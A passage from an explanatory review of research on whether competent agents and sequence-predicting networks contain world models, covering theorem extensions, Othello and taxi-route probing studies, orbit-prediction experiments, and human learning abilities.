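The original theorem requires a deterministic agent and a limit on its failures for every goal. Many real agents choose partly at random and are much better at some goals than at others.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin wins half of these bets without knowing anything. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound is looser.

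Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for deterministic agents. The researcher asks the robot to choose between several successes in a row and several failures in a row. With the sticking door, the best agent prefers three successes (0.7³ = 34%) to one failure (30%), but one failure to four successes (0.7⁴ = 24%). From these two choices alone, the researcher can tell that the probability of success is between 0.68 and 0.72.

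Nayebi replaces the limit on every failure with a limit on the average failure rate over all the bets, and also allows random choices. The more uneven a bet is, the more a wrong choice reduces the chance of success. If one side has an 85% chance and the other 15%, choosing the wrong side reduces the chance of success by 82%, so an agent whose average failure rate on such bets is 5% can choose the wrong side only about 6% of the time. Mistakes on nearly even bets can be frequent because they barely reduce the chance of success, but they also barely shift the estimate. The average error of the extracted model is then at most the sum of two terms, one proportional to 1/√n and the other to the average failure rate. This assumption is more realistic, but the guarantee is also only an average, so the model could be badly wrong about a few transitions.

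### When the agent can't see everything

Richens and colleagues left open whether their theorem holds when part of the state is hidden. Cifuentes shows that it does, even when every state looks the same to the agent. This is less impressive than it seems, because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. There is also no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all its attempts at the door. Its only informed decision is the first one, when it picks the likelier half of the bet. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and might also fail if the agent had a time limit.

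Nayebi uses bets about observations, such as "if you go to the bedroom, you will see the cup". A single yes-or-no bet shows only whether the agent's policy treats the outcome as more or less likely than not, so a robot bets the same way whether it assigns a probability of 60% or 90%. To find the probability, the researcher offers a choice between the bet and a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, and raises that chance until the robot prefers the ticket. This produces a model of what the agent will observe, which doesn't necessarily describe the hidden states behind those observations.

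An agent with a limited view also needs a memory. Two robots in the hall may have identical views, even though one just saw the cup in the kitchen and the other found the kitchen empty. They should bet opposite ways on whether they will find the cup there. Nayebi proves that an agent whose memory is the same in both cases must lose more often than necessary, so a low failure rate requires a memory that distinguishes the two cases.

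In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that aren't told which environment they are in. They prove that when two environments call for incompatible actions at the same point, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a different memory in each when it reaches that point. If its memory also contains enough information to evaluate a suitable set of one-step goals, a researcher can reconstruct the local transition probabilities from that memory.

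They tested this in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork with an upper and a lower arm. In half of the episodes, the actions "up" and "down" are swapped, and the agent isn't told. It can find out only by entering an arm and noticing which way it moved. An agent without memory reached the correct end in 19% of episodes, less than the 50% it could have achieved by always committing to one arm, because contradictory experience kept it from settling on a choice. Agents with memory succeeded in 75–88% of episodes. A memoryless agent that was told whether the actions were swapped always succeeded.

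Yamin and colleagues then tried to predict which version an agent was in from its internal activity. When the agents first arrived at the fork, the predictions were no better than chance. After an agent with memory had tried an arm and come back, the predictions were 97–100% accurate. This supports the theorem, although ForkWorld is a tiny environment built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Both versions also appeared in training, so the agents learned to recognise which of two familiar worlds they were in and did not have to learn a new one.

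### How far the theorem answers Brooks

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Developers who don't explicitly build a world model still face the difficulty of learning one, because a sufficiently competent policy has to contain the same information.

The theorem is a weaker reply to Brooks's doubts about explicit representations. It shows that the policy encodes a model, but Richens and colleagues say this does not mean the agent uses the model to plan. An agent with a good reaction ready for every combination of goal and history would satisfy the theorem. Brooks could accept that such an agent's reactions reflect the structure of its world and still deny that it consults a model.

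The result also depends on which goals the agent is given. The bets in the proof are close to direct questions about probabilities. A robot could reliably fetch cups and shut doors but choose badly when asked to bet on how often a door will stick. The theorem would count this as a high failure rate and so would not apply to the robot. Richens and colleagues note that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals for each transition, and they think other kinds of task would probably work too. They have not proved this for everyday tasks, and a defender of Brooks could reasonably ask them to. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish situations its goals never test.

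### A good model of one domain and none of another

The theorem covers a robot that gets new goals in the flat it knows, but not one that moves to another flat. According to Richens and colleagues, an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

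Suppose a lamp in the hall is on whenever the bedroom door is open. The transition probabilities are the same whether the door switches on the lamp or the lamp's circuit opens the door. The robot can pursue every goal in this flat without knowing which is true, but if someone disconnects the lamp, it will need to know which one is.

The model in the theorem is also just a table of probabilities, with a separate entry for each state, action and outcome. The proof doesn't require the agent to have learned general rules, such as "shut doors block the way", that would also hold in another flat.

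The theorem also doesn't show that an agent can use its model for new purposes. An accurate table contains enough information to plan for any well-defined goal in the same environment, and Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain why training on some tasks produces abilities at others. But in their procedure the researcher extracts the table, and the agent may have no way to do so itself. The table is also not enough to answer every question about the environment. Nayebi shows that even exact transition probabilities, which predict what will follow if the robot opens the door, don't generally determine what would have happened on a past occasion if it had acted differently.

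An agent's competence can be uneven even within one environment. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from the "big world" hypothesis, that the world is too large for any agent to learn completely. They prove that an imperfect deterministic agent that responds only to the current state and its goal will exceed any fixed limit on its failure rate if its goals become long enough. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does 95% as well as possible at each stage does only 8% as well as possible over fifty stages. For these agents, the original theorem's guarantee of an arbitrarily accurate model at great depth has little practical meaning.

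Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. If an agent does well on bets about a particular transition, its policy contains an accurate estimate of that transition, however badly it does elsewhere. Their bound is also much tighter when the failure rate is low and the goals are of moderate length. In one comparison it was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the original theorem. But to certify a transition, their procedure needs the transition's true probability or a good estimate of it, so it can audit an agent in a known test environment but can't certify one in an unknown environment.

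An agent with an incomplete model of a 625-cell maze illustrates the idea. When a key and a door were at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. When a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops. The agent's success depended on whether a task required the part of the maze it modelled well.

A specialised agent may likewise have an accurate model of its own domain and no model of any other, so poor transfer isn't evidence that it has learned only habits. The shopping agents that improved little in other environments may have learned a lot about how the shop works, but in a form that didn't help them in a household or a grid of rooms. The theorem can't establish that they did, because their environments don't meet its assumptions and nobody tested them with the bets it requires.

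The theorem also implies a limit on how general an agent can be. If success at long and varied goals requires an accurate model, an agent can't be reliably competent in a domain whose behaviour it has had no chance to learn. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents will have to learn partly while operating in such domains, and that how quickly they can interact with the environment will limit how fast they learn.

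## Does learning to predict sequences produce a model of what lies behind them?

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent needs an accurate model to reliably achieve many goals that take many steps, but their theorem doesn't cover how the agent would acquire one. Many researchers hope that language models acquire one by learning to predict the next token, because the best way to predict a sequence is often to work out what produced it. For example, someone who knows where a taxi is and how the streets run can tell which turns it could take next. But a network might instead predict well by using rules of thumb that hold for its training sequences and fail elsewhere.

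Researchers have studied this question in small worlds whose rules they know completely, such as a board game, a street map or a planet's orbit. They train a network on sequences from one of these worlds and then examine how much of the world it has learned.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips all the enemy discs it traps in a line, so the colours on the board depend on the whole history of the game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its only task was to predict the next move.

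In new Othello games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one particular move from the training data, the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

Researchers tested whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board by training a probe, a much smaller network that predicts from Othello-GPT's internal activity whether each square is empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe got about 1.7% of the squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on a network with random weights, so most of the information came from what Othello-GPT had learned rather than from the probe's own calculations.

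Li and colleagues then altered the internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and let the network continue. If the network used this representation to choose moves, its predictions should fit the altered board. They did, with an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, compared with 2.68 when the original predictions were checked against the altered boards. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce.

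Later work strengthened this evidence. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a much simpler probe can recover the board if it sorts discs into "mine" and "yours", according to whose turn it is, instead of black and white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board's layout with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled boards.

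### Taxi routes without a coherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* by training transformers on routes through Manhattan. They generated these routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. The transformers received each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and never saw the map, which has 4,580 intersections.

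A network trained on the shortest taxi routes seemed to have learned the map. Of its routes between new pairs of places, 97% were the shortest possible. Nearly all its turns were legal, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had to take a detour, and counted how many routes remained valid.

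| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The random-walk set was far larger than the others, but size can't fully explain the result. The routes with simulated traffic had 14 times as many tokens as the plain shortest routes and were used to train a much larger network, yet that network handled detours no better. A more likely explanation is that efficient routes contain little information about what happens off them. The same pattern appeared in Othello, where a network trained on random games kept making legal moves after forced detours, while one trained on tournament games failed immediately.

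Vafa and colleagues also explain why predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Suppose two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A program that names a column at random has no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, every continuation that is valid after one is valid after the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 for treating such routes alike, and the network trained on random walks scored 0.50. When they drew the street map implied by the routes from the network trained on random walks, it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Correct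 routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a far better map, so random errors alone didn't explain the faults.

Short training accounts for part of this. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found that a network was still learning after the single pass through the random walks used in the original study, so they trained it for six passes. With 75% of turns replaced, 85% of routes were then valid, up from 74%, but the map was still inconsistent.

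### What a learner assumes when it meets something new

These tests examine a network at the task it was trained for, but a general world model would also have to help it learn new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues therefore studied what trained networks do with a few examples of a new task (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025).

Examples alone never determine the answer for a new case. Suppose a task has four inputs, each with the answer 0 or 1, and a learner has seen two of the answers. The other two could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1. If all of these are equally likely, any method of guessing will be right half the time on average. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) shows more generally that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every rule that could have produced the data.

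A learner can only do better than chance if it favours some rules over others and the world follows rules of the kind it favours. This preference is called an inductive bias, and a world model should supply one. A driver with a mental map who learns that a corner floods when it rains will expect it to flood whichever way she gets there, whereas a driver who remembers only lists of turns might connect the flood with one particular route.

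Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a test, the inductive bias probe. (It is unrelated to the probes that recover a board from internal activity.) For a world with a limited number of states, it works as follows:

1. The researcher gives each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. The researcher trains a copy of the network on a few sequences, each with the label of the state it leads to. The published tests used 100 examples.
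3. The copy predicts labels for other sequences.
4. The researcher repeats this with new random labels, 100 times in the published tests, and looks for patterns across all the predictions.

The predictions can't be marked right or wrong, since an unseen state could have either label. But if the network has learned the world's states, sequences that lead to the same state should get the same prediction. Vafa and colleagues measure this in two ways:

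- respecting state = probability that the predictions for two sequences agree, if both lead to the same state;
- distinguishing state = 1 − probability that the predictions for two sequences agree, if they lead to different states.

### The test on a short line

One of their worlds is a line of five positions. The agent starts at position 1, on the left, and each token moves it right (R), moves it left (L) or leaves it where it is. The sequence "R" ends at position 2. "R L R" also ends there, after going to position 2 and back to 1. "R R" ends at position 3.

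Imagine two learners that have each trained on four small datasets. One has learned the positions. The other only notices whether a sequence has more than one move. They might make these predictions:

| Dataset | Position learner: R, R L R, R R | Length learner: R, R L R, R R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

"R" and "R L R" lead to the same state. The position learner gives them the same label in all four datasets, so its score for respecting state is 4/4 = 1. The length learner does so in two of them, so its score is 2/4 = 0.5, no better than guessing.

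"R R" leads to a different state from "R" and "R L R", so there are two pairs to compare. For the position learner, each pair agrees in two of the four datasets, so its score for distinguishing state is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For the length learner, "R" and "R R" agree in two datasets, but "R L R" and "R R" agree in all four. The average agreement is 0.75, so the score is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

The position learner's score of 0.5 is what a perfect learner would get, because random labels for two different positions match half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect on both measures and 0 is uninformative. A good score on one measure means little without the other. A learner that gives every sequence the same label gets a perfect score for respecting state, even though it can't tell any states apart. Random guessing scores well for distinguishing states but badly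 for respecting them.

After training on sequences from the five-position line, every type of network tested always predicted a legal next move. Yet the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores generally fell as the line grew from two positions to five, and the transformer consistently scored lowest.

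Teoh and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this ranking. An LSTM carries a summary of fixed size from one step to the next, so it has to compress earlier tokens. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so nothing in its training forces it to summarise "R L R" as "position 2".

### Accurate orbits and false laws of gravity

The best-known experiment by Vafa and colleagues takes its cue from the history of astronomy. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted orbits very well but applied to nothing else. Isaac Newton later derived them from a law of gravity that also covers many other kinds of motion:

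F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between the planet and the sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The experiment tested whether a network that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, has also learned Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, which gave 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R², a measure of fit, above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

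They then applied the inductive bias probe. In Newton's mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. They trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

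Next, they trained the network to predict the force itself. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They repeated this with the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the predictions followed. For five random samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies, the search found five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a check, they gave a very simple learner the true states instead of the orbits, and the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

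Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The results are better evidence that the network had no law of gravity than that it had five. The formulas themselves deserve little weight, because a program that searches for formulas will return one no matter how erratic the predictions are.

The test may also seem unfair, because Newton's formula requires the planet's mass, and a planet much lighter than its sun follows the same orbit whatever its mass. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true force values from each test system in the training data, so the network only had to work out how the force changes with distance. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁ / eʳ, was simpler but still wrong.

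### Legal moves instead of boards

The inductive bias probe's results on Othello seem to contradict the earlier evidence from Othello-GPT. Vafa and colleagues compared networks trained on 20 million games with networks that started the small tasks from random weights.

| Type of network | Respecting state, untrained | Respecting state, trained | Distinguishing state, untrained | Distinguishing state, trained |
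|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Learning Othello didn't make the transformer any better at treating two routes to the same board alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart. The other networks, which all carry a summary from step to step, improved on the first measure and declined on the second. (The untrained RNN's 0.99 is probably a result of nearly random answers.)

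The trained networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. For the transformer, the score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. This makes sense because the network was originally trained only to predict legal moves, and for that task two boards with the same legal moves are interchangeable.

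The conflict with Othello-GPT is smaller than it looks. Li and colleagues showed that the network's activity encodes the board and that this encoding affects its choice of moves, the task it was trained for. They didn't test whether the network uses the same representation when it learns a different task. Vafa and colleagues' own results also suggest that such a network can. When they trained networks to judge which colour had more discs on the board, a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that hadn't. The transformer with the earlier training also did better on two other questions about the board.

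The inductive bias probe is a harsher test because its labels are arbitrary. A network can't infer one board's label from another's, so it gets credit only for recognising that different sequences of moves have led to the same board. Few useful tasks are like this. Vafa and colleagues reply that networks with better scores on the probe also did better on the three questions about the board, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, though they calculated these correlations from only five types of network.

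Studies of individual neurons suggest how a network could represent the board accurately without a compact set of rules. A person can follow a game of Othello by updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't work through 50 moves one after another. It seems to combine many small rules instead. One neuron responds if a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the network's estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player's colour. This rule is sometimes wrong, and other rules then correct it. It also applies only to those squares, so the network needs separate rules for the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

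The researchers who found this rule in 2024 called the network's method a "bag of heuristics", although they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a more compact algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for such neurons automatically. Vafa and colleagues cite a similar finding about how language models do arithmetic. A large enough collection of heuristics can give the right board in nearly every familiar game. But a learner with a separate rule for each pattern and place has to relearn much of what it knew when the board or the game's rules change, unlike a learner with a general rule for flipping discs.

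### How to make a transformer compute forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of specific design choices, and that three simple changes can produce a network that represents Newton's forces.

Liu and colleagues begin with how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more closely related than those for distant ones, so the network had to learn the order of space from the data. The published network had done this only roughly. The coordinates Liu and colleagues recovered from the tokens' internal codes matched the true ones with an R² of 0.86, and in these codes a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clusters. Without accurate distances, the network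 can't accurately compute a force that depends on them. The remedy is to use fewer intervals or to supply the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Vafa and colleagues found that ordinary numbers worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up. The network bases each prediction on its earlier ones, so small mistakes grow until the predicted orbit sends the planet into the sun or off into space. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from such mistakes. Networks using ordinary numbers then predicted orbits better than those using tokens, whatever the amount of training data.

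These two changes still didn't produce Newton's law. The third was to shorten the context window. Newton's law determines a planet's acceleration from its current position, and over a short time step

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Two positions are therefore enough. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different window lengths and used linear probes to look for the force in the networks' internal activity. The probes recovered the force almost exactly when the window was two positions (R² of about 0.999), but less accurately when it was 100 (R² of about 0.9).

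The activity of the network with the long window instead encoded the ellipse's length, width and orientation, with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the short window. The network apparently fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. It also predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian network, because an estimate based on many positions is less sensitive to noise.

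So a network can predict accurately without Newton's law and still have a compact and correct description of its world. The ellipse describes a planet's undisturbed orbit well, but it would be of little use for a spacecraft that fires its engine. A model based on forces would still apply in that case. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the underlying mechanism lets a network generalise far beyond its training data, but they didn't test this.

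### Can a remedy that depends on the answer be general?

Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law. The longer window gave better predictions, so a researcher who was looking for an unknown law and kept the most accurate network would have chosen one that had learned ellipses instead of Newton's law.

In their defence, they assumed much less than Newton's law. They assumed only that nearby points in space are similar, that a predictor should tolerate small errors and that the immediate past determines what happens next. These assumptions hold for many physical systems. Earlier programs that rediscovered laws of physics usually had much more specific knowledge built in. The no-free-lunch theorem also implies that every learner needs some inductive bias, so the fact that people supplied one isn't an objection in itself.

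But an agent that works in many domains would need an inductive bias that suits all of them, or a way to choose the right one for each. A window of two observations works for planets because their positions reveal nearly everything that matters. It would fail for the robot in the flat, because the observation that the kitchen was empty would drop out of the window after two more.

Liu and colleagues also don't address part of the original result. They found the forces with linear probes, and they acknowledge that this required them to know what to look for. Like the evidence from Othello-GPT, this shows what the network represents while it does its original task. Vafa and colleagues had shown that their network couldn't learn to predict forces from a few examples, and Liu and colleagues report no such test of the Newtonian network. Liu and colleagues also used simpler systems in which the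 sun always had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on that mass.

Teoh and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no knowledge of the domain. Besides predicting the next token, their network learns to predict its own next internal state from its current state and that token. They prove that a network that did both perfectly would form a belief state, like the robot's running estimate of where the cup is. This training rewards the network for summarising the past compactly, without specifying what the summary should contain.

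On the taxi routes, the method raised the share of valid routes under heavy detours from 85% to 95%. Two routes to the same place led to identical continuations in 71% of cases, up from 65%, so the network still often failed to identify its location. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports more consistent representations on the taxi routes after training networks to predict several tokens ahead. The benefit is much less clear for ordinary text. In Teoh and colleagues' experiments with 1.3-billion-parameter language models, the average score on common benchmarks rose only from 58.8% to 59.2%.

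Another option is to train language models explicitly to simulate environments, as *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) does, instead of hoping that ordinary prediction will produce a model of the environment.

### From small networks to frontier models

The networks in these experiments are far smaller than the models behind today's leading agents, and each learned a single kind of sequence. A frontier model's training data includes physics textbooks, street directions and the rules of Othello, and the model can reason at length before it answers. The experiments prove that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent world model in a network of any size, but they can't show how often large models have this weakness.

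In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about how three people could be seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues left only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, scoring 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the test mainly shows that a model can get a perfect score on a task and still give inconsistent answers about the same situation.

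In an appendix to the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested three stronger models on orbits: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the true strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the others. The prompt said the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the numbers were forces. The masses within one solar system don't change, so a constant divided by the squared distance would have fitted all ten numbers. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were wrong, though simpler than those from the small network.

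All three models had surely met Newton's law many times in training, so their failure suggests that they didn't recognise where it applied, rather than that they had never learned it. But the test covered only five solar systems. The models also had to write out hundreds of numbers in their answers, and the researchers couldn't retrain them as they had retrained the small network. A model that could write and run a program might have done better.

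*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested how well models can use a structure they have just learned from their context window. It gave them a random walk through an unfamiliar arrangement of states, such as a line, and then a task that depended on the arrangement. Many of the frontier models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did markedly better than smaller open-weight models, especially on lines, but none solved the task completely. Most of these frontier models predicted the next step of the walk reasonably well, so prediction was again easier for them than using the underlying arrangement. They did better on the task when the prompt included guidance about the arrangement.

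GPT-5 did better than small models, so we can't assume that later models fail as often as the transformers trained on orbits or taxi routes. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. The inductive bias probe requires retraining a model a hundred times, which outsiders can't do with the leading commercial models, so evidence about those models has to come from how they behave in unfamiliar situations.

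## Which tools do people use to learn from general experience, and do agents have them?

People also need an inductive bias to learn from a few examples, and theirs seems to suit many domains. Someone trying an unfamiliar video game can usually work out its aim within minutes. AI researchers who want agents to learn this way have focused on four human abilities: early knowledge of objects and minds, learning from little data, breaking tasks into reusable parts, and curiosity.

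### What infants expect of objects and people

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that infants have inborn systems, called core knowledge, for representing objects, space, number and beings that act on purpose. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) reviews the evidence for it. At two months, infants expect an object to hold together, move along a smooth path and not pass through other objects or vanish. At about six months, they expect a liquid to get through some barriers that stop a solid object. Infants also expect other people to have goals and pursue them efficiently.

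Lake and colleagues argue that this knowledge works more like a theory than a list of cues. Suppose one person walks towards a box and another blocks the way. Infants probably see the second person as a hindrance. But if the box contains something harmful and the first person doesn't know it, the second person is helping. A learner that represents goals and beliefs can work out each case, while one that relies on cues needs a new cue for every such twist, much as Othello-GPT seems to need separate rules for different parts of the board.

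They leave open how much of this knowledge is inborn. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) put more weight on evolution. They point out that no animal starts with a randomly wired brain, and that infants' blurred vision and limited muscle control simplify what they have to learn first. They suggest that developers imitate this with two nested loops of training, though they have not built a working system. In the inner loop, an agent learns during its "lifetime". The outer loop adjusts the agent's starting state so that later lifetimes go better.

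Early attempts to teach machines about objects produced narrow skills. Researchers at Facebook trained a network called PhysNet to predict from a picture whether a tower of two to four blocks would fall. According to Lake and colleagues, it matched people's accuracy on photographs of real towers, but it needed 100,000 to 200,000 training scenes and could make only that prediction. People can also predict what would happen if someone glued two blocks together or replaced one with a block of lead.

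Newer systems learn from video. Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts a compressed representation of what comes next, rather than the image itself. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a robot using V-JEPA 2 learned to move objects on command, including objects it had never seen. This is some evidence of general knowledge about objects, although a one-year-old understands much more than how to move things.

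Language models are trained on many descriptions of falling objects and of people's motives, so they can answer many questions about both in words. Their vision is weaker. *BabyVision* (January 2026) compares models directly with children of different ages on visual tasks that require as little language as possible. It reports that models fall below human visual development, but cautions that a model may see more than its verbal answers reveal. The benchmark also predates the current leading models, and a model that fails to trace a line through a picture may still understand that solid objects don't pass through each other.

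### Hours of play and words of text

In the Atari game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding bears and other hazards. DeepMind's 2015 system DQN learned the game from the screen and the score. Lake and colleagues compare it with a professional gamer who practised for about two hours. DQN practised for the equivalent of 924 hours and reached less than 10% of the gamer's score. An improved version's play was close to random after two hours. It reached 19% of the gamer's score after 116 hours and eventually reached 83%.

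Two of Lake's co-authors, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, then tried the game. They watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and beat the professional's average of 4,335 points within 20 minutes of practice. The experiment was informal, but the difference is too large for the details to matter much.

People also learn a model of the game, in the sense used for the robot in the flat, so they can pursue goals other than a high score. A person who has played Frostbite for a few minutes can try to get the lowest possible score, collect as many fish as possible or beat a friend by a narrow margin. DQN has learned a policy and would need retraining for each of these goals.

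A reviewer of the article objected that the comparison was unfair because people bring years of experience to a new game, while DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point. People never start from scratch, so a machine also needs prior knowledge to learn as quickly, whether its developers build that knowledge in or the machine learns it earlier.

Later systems closed much of the gap within single games. EfficientZero, from 2021, learns a model of each game and plans with it. On a standard set of 26 Atari games, it beat the human benchmark in the median game after about two hours of play. But it starts afresh with every game, so two hours of Frostbite don't help it learn the next one. Sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs, is therefore separate from transfer, or how much learning one task helps with learning another.

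Language models need far more words than children do. A child has heard up to 100 million words by the age of 13, according to a common estimate. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is over 100,000 times as many words. This ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency because the child also sees and handles the things people talk about, and the model learns much that no child knows, including law, chemistry and dozens of languages.

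The Transformer article's author qualified for a driving test in Florida after 50 supervised hours, whereas the software in Waymo's driverless taxis has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. But the taxis' mileage includes all their commercial trips, so it doesn't show how many miles the software needed to drive as well as a person. The author had also spent about sixteen years before then watching traffic and moving around.

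The more useful measure for an agent in a new domain is how much further experience it needs after pretraining, which depends on how it learns. In-context learning can work from a handful of examples. RL is much slower. Dupoux and colleagues call it "notoriously sample-inefficient", and Cheng and colleagues' models needed thousands of graded answers for each training step. A current agent can therefore learn a new rule quickly while the rule stays in its context window, but training the same rule into its weights takes a great deal of practice data.

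### Options and sub-goals

A person who plans a journey thinks about getting to the station, not about each step on the pavement. In 1999 the computer scientists Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave this idea a mathematical form, which they called an option. An option is a course of action that lasts several steps but that an agent can choose as if it were a single action. It consists of

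- the states in which the agent can start it;
- a policy to follow while it runs;
- a rule for when it ends.

The robot in the flat could have an option called "enter the bedroom". It can start this option in the hall. The policy is to open the door if it is shut and then move right, and the option ends when the robot is in the bedroom.

Options make planning easier because they shorten plans. The robot has five basic actions, so there are 5¹², or about 244 million, possible sequences of 12 actions. If it has five options that take about four steps each, it can cover the same 12 steps with three choices, and there are only 5³ = 125 possible sequences. But it may miss a good plan that its options can't produce.

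To plan with an option, the agent needs a model of it. This model doesn't have to predict every step. It only has to predict where the agent will be when the option ends and how much reward it will collect on the way. If an option takes k steps and brings rewards r₁ to rₖ, then

value of the option = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ × (value of the state where it ends).

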